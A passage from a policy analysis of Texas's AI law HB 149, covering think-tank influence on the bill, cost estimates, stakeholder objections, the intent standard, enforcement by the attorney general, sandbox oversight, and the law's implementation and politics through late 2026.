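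Whiting and Dunmoyer called data privacy the "cornerstone" of responsible AI policy. They wanted people to be able to find out whether developers were using their data to train AI, correct or delete that data, and opt out. HB 149 instead lets developers train AI on biometric identifiers without consent. Its one small change to HB 4, the state's 2023 privacy law, requires companies that process personal data for others to also help protect data that an AI system collects, stores or processes.

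HB 4 already gives Texans rights over their personal data and requires some companies to assess the risks of using it, as a defender of HB 149 could point out. But Whiting and Dunmoyer knew HB 4 well and still thought AI needed its own version of those protections.

TPPF did not propose the intent standard, the most important feature of HB 149. In its account of Colorado's law, the foundation reported Governor Jared Polis's complaint that the law regulated the results of AI use "regardless of intent", but did not say whether it agreed with him.

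### From "strongest" to "light touch"

"Any AI bill should be the strongest consumer protection bill in the nation," Whiting and Dunmoyer wrote. They also called for "light-touch regulatory certainty". The two goals are easier to reconcile given the paper's examples of heavy regulation, the European Union's AI Act and SB 1047. Whiting and Dunmoyer faulted both for demanding too much disclosure and reporting before a developer could train a system or put it on the market. Audits and appeals might seem modest by comparison. They described notice, consent and even a right to opt out of training as "reasonable baseline requirements".

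By April 2025 the phrase "light touch framework" was being applied to a bill with far fewer requirements. The press release on House passage used it for HB 149, which had no audits, no impact assessments and no right to opt out of training. *HB 149 Legislative Priority*, a review of the bill by the legislative group Texas Policy Research, described the House committee's rewrite as "a deliberate effort to soften the bill's regulatory burden". The rewrite removed the consumer's right to appeal. Dunmoyer testified for the bill both before and after this change, and TPPF does not appear to have objected to it in public.

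TPPF may have preferred a weak law to none. HB 1709, which contained much of what Whiting and Dunmoyer wanted, never reached a committee. National politics probably mattered too. In November 2024 the two wrote mostly about human dignity and dismissed the industry's case against state regulation as "unpersuasive". After Donald Trump returned to office, Dunmoyer and Gee spoke of "American dominance" and a "Golden Age of American Innovation", and the memo defended Texas's bills as part of the president's agenda. Neither explanation excuses TPPF's failure to mention what had been dropped, since it could have welcomed the bill and still said that it wanted more.

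### How much TPPF influenced the law

When the Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF) announced *Promise and Peril*, it said the paper provided "definitions and legislative frameworks for policymakers to adopt".

TPPF also had access to Capriglione, the bill's author, and Amanda Crawford, who then ran DIR. Both were on its panel on 21 November 2024. According to the invitation (Texas Public Policy Foundation, 2024), Whiting would describe the foundation's role in "advancing a framework for responsible AI in Texas". Capriglione told the audience that he was still drafting his bill, according to Texas Scorecard. Dunmoyer said at the event that TPPF would work for the "strongest, most pro-innovation, pro-consumer AI bill in the country".

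But Capriglione's first draft was already circulating, and every match in the table has another plausible source. For the cure period and enforcement by the attorney general, that source is HB 4, which Whiting and Dunmoyer cited as their own model for both. Capriglione had championed that law two years earlier, so he would have known about it without TPPF.

HB 1709 supplied other parts of HB 149, including preemption of local rules. It drew on Colorado's law and may also have drawn on the European Union's, which the Tribune named as Capriglione's model. A hostile opinion piece in UnHerd pointed to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with a working group that coordinated similar bills in several states. Capriglione sat on the group's steering committee.

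TPPF had little to do with the sandbox. Whiting and Dunmoyer wrote one sentence about the idea: "Lawmakers should also consider regulatory sandboxes." The Tribune credited a recommendation by the House select committee on AI, and HB 1709 already contained a sandbox. Whiting and Dunmoyer also did not propose a new council. Texas had created an AI advisory council in 2023, which Capriglione co-chaired, and it disbanded after reporting in December 2024.

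Whiting and Dunmoyer quoted the OECD's definition of AI and called it a "landmark", and the definition in the enacted text is almost the same. The Texas Legislature's March text had defined AI by its use of machine learning, so legislators switched to the OECD's language after Dunmoyer first testified. He could have suggested the change, but so could anyone else, because the OECD's definition is public and widely known. In their policy section, Whiting and Dunmoyer relied on a different definition, from the 2023 law that created the advisory council.

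TPPF's strongest claim to have changed the bill's text concerns private lawsuits. In November 2024, Whiting and Dunmoyer advised against allowing them, and Capriglione removed the provision from his draft before filing HB 1709 in December. The timing is consistent with TPPF's influence, but other free-market groups were attacking the draft in the same period, and Colorado's law also ruled out private lawsuits.

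The TPPF proposals that appear in HB 149 are mostly ones that Texas legislators had used before or that businesses would have wanted anyway, so they are weaker evidence of TPPF's influence than a distinctive proposal would be. HB 149 does not require third-party audits, which Whiting and Dunmoyer called "the gold standard". If it did, it would be reasonable to suspect that TPPF had helped draft it.

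TPPF's support may have mattered more than its ideas. Other free-market groups opposed HB 149, including Americans for Prosperity and, as Bloomberg Government reported, the R Street Institute. An endorsement from a prominent conservative think tank gave Republican legislators an answer to those critics. No public evidence shows that the endorsement changed any votes, and very few House members voted against the bill in April.

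## Objections from both sides and the record since January 2026

Free-market groups wanted legislators to reject HB 149 or shrink it further. Consumer advocates mostly accepted the bill but wanted stronger enforcement. Some supporters of the bill were lukewarm. The Insights Association, a trade group for market researchers, called it "a sensible, measured approach" but said it preferred federal rules, according to the Texas House of Representatives' *Compilation of Public Comments* (2025).

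### Whether Texas needed the law

In Texas Policy Research's *HB 149*, a review of the House committee's version, the group urged legislators to vote no unless they amended the bill. It objected mainly to the cost and to the growth of state government. The Legislative Budget Board had estimated that the bill would cost $25.06 million through August 2027 and more than $10 million a year after that. The state would hire 20 people. Doubling the annual figures in the review gives this rough breakdown:

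| Expense | Cost over two years |
|---|---|
| 12 employees in the attorney general's office | $2.5 million |
| 8 employees at DIR | $2.1 million |
| Cloud computing, security audits and vendor support at DIR | $6.0 million |
| Complaint and case management systems for the attorney general | $4.2 million |
| Equipment, retirement contributions and other operating costs | $1.4 million |
| Remainder | $8.8 million |

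The remainder probably includes expert consultants, whom the group mentions without giving a figure. Texas Policy Research's *Texas AI Regulation and the Case for Federal Preemption* adds the costs of two other AI laws from the same session, SB 1964 and HB 2818, which created an AI division at DIR. Together, the three laws would cost about $40 million.

That is still a tiny part of a two-year state budget of more than $300 billion. The group worried more that the council, though only advisory, would gradually take on more power. It proposed a formal review of the council by 2030 and wanted to remove its open-ended duty to study ethics.

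The group also feared that startups and open-source developers could not afford to answer the attorney general's demands for information. It suggested lighter rules for businesses with fewer than 25 employees or less than $10 million in revenue. HB 1709 had an exemption for small businesses, but HB 149 does not. Small firms have less need for an exemption under HB 149, because most of them will never have to send the state anything.

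NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, had different complaints about the March text. In its testimony, it accepted the limits on government and the narrow ban on child sexual abuse material, but attacked the ban on political viewpoint discrimination as a repeat of HB 20, an earlier Texas content moderation law it had challenged at the Supreme Court. It also thought the bill's unclear definition of "intent" could make developers liable for illegal material that users prompted their systems to produce.

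Czerniawski (2025), who testified for Americans for Prosperity, cited the same Supreme Court case, *Moody v. NetChoice*. He warned that taxpayers would have to pay to defend the viewpoint ban in court. He thought the real problem was government officials pressing platforms to remove posts, which legislators should address in a separate bill. He preferred Utah's sandbox program and the "Right to Compute" bills in New Hampshire and Montana.

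The Texas e-Health Alliance, a health technology group, was neutral and asked for technical changes. Legislators were more willing to fix specific problems like these than to shrink the bill again:

| Objection or request | Raised by | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the viewpoint ban | NetChoice, Czerniawski | Dropped |
| Protect developers from liability for what users do | NetChoice | Included as a defense |
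| Clarify "intent" | NetChoice | Not defined |
| Allow for emergencies and patients' representatives in health care notices | Texas e-Health Alliance | Included |
| Clarify the status of public hospitals | Texas e-Health Alliance | Hospital districts do not count as government |
| Exempt noncommercial open-source developers | Texas Policy Research | Not included |
| Investigate only deployed systems | Texas Policy Research | Partly met: no penalties unless someone has deployed the system |
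| Stop the council from studying ethics | Texas Policy Research | Not included |

Removing the viewpoint ban met the main constitutional objection, but not the objection that existing laws were enough. Texas Policy Research repeated the second objection in 2026 in *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*. The national report, *The AI Terrible Ten*, drew examples from Colorado, California and New York and mentioned Texas as part of a wider trend. Texas Policy Research did not identify any company that HB 149 had burdened or driven away.

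Paxton's suit against OpenAI better supports the argument, because he brought it under the state's older deceptive trade practices law, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). But that law does not require government agencies to disclose their chatbots or forbid them to give residents social scores. HB 149 is easiest to defend as a set of limits on government, and even NetChoice and Americans for Prosperity liked those limits.

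### Whether an intent standard protects people

In its analysis of the May 2025 version of the bill, the Senate explained why Texas needed it by citing witnesses who had warned that unchecked AI systems "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions". But most of HB 149's bans do not apply to inadvertent harm.

Suppose a hospital's software gives patients from one ethnic group too low a priority because its designers trained it on flawed records. Nobody intended this, so neither the hospital nor the designers have violated the discrimination clause. The hospital must tell patients that it uses AI in their care, but this notice would not reveal the bias.

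Ferraro and Saber predicted that the state would review many companies under the law but punish few. Like Norton Rose Fulbright, they advised companies to record what they intended their systems to do. A dishonest company's records could mislead the state unless investigators found private messages that contradicted them.

A defender of the standard could reply that HB 149 leaves other antidiscrimination laws in place. Some of those laws cover unintended discrimination, so the victims may still have a case. The standard also protects a company from penalties for a result it could not have foreseen. But it gives the same protection to a company that foresaw the result and did nothing, which is harder to justify. A rule against recklessness would have protected the first company but not the second.

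Anton Dahbura, an AI researcher at Johns Hopkins University, took no side on whether to regulate AI. He told The Texas Tribune that any rules should hold people accountable for harm or illegal acts, whatever tools they used. On that view, an unfair loan refusal should have the same legal consequences whether a clerk or a program made it. HB 149 instead creates special rules for AI, most of which depend on what someone intended.

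Paxton sued OpenAI under an older law, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards were failing. This approach can be much easier because the state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to harm anyone. Smalley reported that the state was seeking up to $10,000 per violation, which is no more than the lowest penalty under HB 149. Paxton therefore had some reason other than larger fines for choosing the older law. He may have wanted an easier case to prove, or wanted to avoid the 60-day cure period or include events from before HB 149 took effect.

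### Whether the attorney general should be the only enforcer

Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, liked HB 149's focus on "real harms" but objected to the ban on private lawsuits. He told The Texas Tribune that such laws often amount to "a lot of nice words and sentiments" and that citizens need to be able to sue. TPPF feared that private suits would clog the courts. Dunmoyer pointed out that Texans could complain to the attorney general online.

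A complaint is a poor substitute for a lawsuit. The Texas Attorney General's office tells people that it cannot give them legal advice, that their complaints are open to the public, and that they may never hear from it again. Even a successful complaint brings the injured person no money.

The fear of excessive litigation is less convincing for this act than it was for HB 1709. Where the act requires intent, a private plaintiff would have to prove it, as the state does, and few people could afford to sue without strong evidence. The disclosure and biometric rules do not require intent and could have led to many private suits, but legislators could have allowed private suits only for intentional violations.

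One precedent supports TPPF's side by suggesting that a single public enforcer can win a very large case. Texas's biometric consent law, like HB 149, has no private right of action, yet Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion over facial recognition, as Smalley noted. However, Texas passed that law in 2009 and did not sue anyone under it until 2022.

An attorney general may also have political reasons for choosing whom to sue. Klibanoff reported that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. Musk's chatbot, Grok, had drawn criticism for letting users make sexual deepfakes, including of children. California's attorney general opened an investigation, but Texas took no action against Musk.

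This does not prove favoritism, because HB 149's sole-intent requirement might have protected Grok's maker anyway. But if an attorney general did spare an ally, no one else in Texas could bring the case under the act.

### Whether anyone watches the sandbox closely enough

Texas Appleseed, a nonprofit that works on issues such as consumer lending, did not oppose HB 149 but worried about the sandbox. At the Senate hearing, Ann Baddour, who directs its Fair Financial Services Project, suggested giving the council "examination authority", according to The Dallas Express. Bank regulators have this kind of power, which lets them inspect a bank's records without waiting for a customer to complain. Baddour said bad practices might otherwise stay hidden until they had hurt people.

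The legislature did not give the council that power. The fiscal note on the final bill describes a looser arrangement, in which DIR works with other state agencies to oversee participants. The companies write the quarterly reports on their own tests.

A lender might use the sandbox to test software that sets interest rates. If the software overcharges some borrowers and the lender doesn't notice, the overcharging won't appear in its quarterly report. Borrowers could complain, but they would first have to know that others were getting better rates.

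The Texas e-Health Alliance had the opposite concern, asking why companies needed to report every quarter when a test could last 36 months, which works out to 12 reports. Baddour's proposal would address the weakness better than more reports would, since an examiner could look for problems a company had missed or left out. Examinations would cost money, though, and might discourage companies from joining. The legislature could have limited them to tests involving credit, medical care or other serious risks.

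### The first eleven months

The attorney general's office probably met the 1 September 2026 deadline for its complaint form. A development copy of its website already included the form on 24 June, though that doesn't prove the public could use it in time. According to Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page*, the Government Code separately requires the attorney general to create a web page for AI complaints with help from the Department of Information Resources. The same form may also meet that requirement.

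News coverage through early December 2026 shows no sign of any investigation or lawsuit under HB 149. Some enforcement could have escaped notice, because the attorney general can demand information without announcing it, and a company that fixes a violation within 60 days never goes to court.

Paxton was willing to pursue technology companies. Within a few days in May 2026, he sued Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp under the deceptive trade practices law and opened an investigation into Meta's AI-powered smart glasses, according to the law firm Crowell's alert *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026). The glasses could raise questions under HB 149 if they capture faceprints, but the biometric consent law would also cover that.

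The council had no members for at least the law's first seven months. In August, Sauerhoff told DIR's board that appointments were still pending, Industry Insider reported. It is unclear whether anyone has joined since. Until it has members, the council cannot advise on the sandbox or study whether technology companies censor users.

DIR does not appear to have adopted rules for the private sandbox, and it is unclear whether any company has joined. The department adopted AI rules in February, but Industry Insider described them as a code of ethics and minimum standards for government agencies. The six projects DIR has begun with state agencies belong to the separate sandbox under SB 1964.

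Government disclosure has moved faster. DIR has a standard notice, AI System Facts, for agencies and local governments to post wherever the public uses their AI systems. Agencies don't have to send their completed notices to DIR, so it has no automatic way of knowing who has complied.

A lack of funding may explain part of the delay. It is unclear whether the legislature appropriated the estimated $25 million for 2026 and 2027, and HB 149 excuses state agencies from duties that the legislature has not funded. GovTech's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI* reports that DIR has requested about $7.1 million for AI work in 2028 and 2029. DIR's staff and technology for HB 149 alone would cost about $8.1 million over two years, according to 2025 estimates, and DIR must also carry out SB 1964 and HB 2818. Unless it has money for this work elsewhere in its budget, it is planning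 a smaller program than legislators expected.

### Federal pressure on state AI laws

On 1 July 2025, nine days after Abbott signed HB 149, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the budget bill of the federal moratorium that had worried him.

The Trump administration then tried measures that did not need a vote in Congress. Its AI Action Plan, published that month, told federal agencies to avoid sending AI funding to states with burdensome AI rules, though it accepted that states could pass prudent ones. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money.

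An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and HB 149 took effect three weeks later. Because HB 149 has an intent standard and requires no routine reports, it also looks like a less likely target than Colorado's law, which the order criticized by name for banning algorithmic discrimination. The attorney general's power to demand information may be more open to challenge, because the order also objects to state laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

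Texas Policy Research wanted Congress to replace state AI laws with a single federal framework. It argued that large companies can pay lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules while small ones cannot. This is a better argument against laws that require audits and annual reports than against HB 149, which a company can usually obey without changing how it does business in other states.

### The 2026 election and House Bill 914

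In November 2026 Texans replaced the officials who control most of the act's implementation. State Representative Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, defeated Abbott, as Radcliffe reported in *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream* (2026). Nathan Johnson will be the first Democratic attorney general in almost 30 years, according to Klibanoff's *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general's office in big upset* (2026). The Republican lieutenant governor also lost, as Klibanoff and Mahajan reported in *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance* (2026).

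The governor and lieutenant governor together appoint five of the council's seven members. If those seats are still empty in January 2027, Democrats will be able to choose a majority of the first council. Abbott and the outgoing lieutenant governor could prevent this by filling the seats before leaving office.

Johnson and his Republican opponent, Mayes Middleton, both voted for HB 149 as state senators in May 2025, when the Senate passed it 31 to 0. Johnson and Hinojosa have promised more regulation of industry and more consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. As attorney general, Johnson could send more demands for information and take complaints more seriously, but only the legislature can relax the intent standard or shorten the cure period.

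HB 914, filed for the 2027 session by Representative Suleman Lalani, would extend HB 149's disclosure duty beyond government agencies to businesses, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*. Lalani supported HB 149 as a co-author.

HB 914 would require a bank to tell customers, before or at the start of a conversation, that its customer service chatbot is AI. This is close to what TPPF proposed in 2024. If the bill passes unchanged, it would take effect on 1 September 2027. Because the bill extends an existing duty, a business that failed to give the notice would presumably get the same 60 days to fix the problem before the attorney general could sue.
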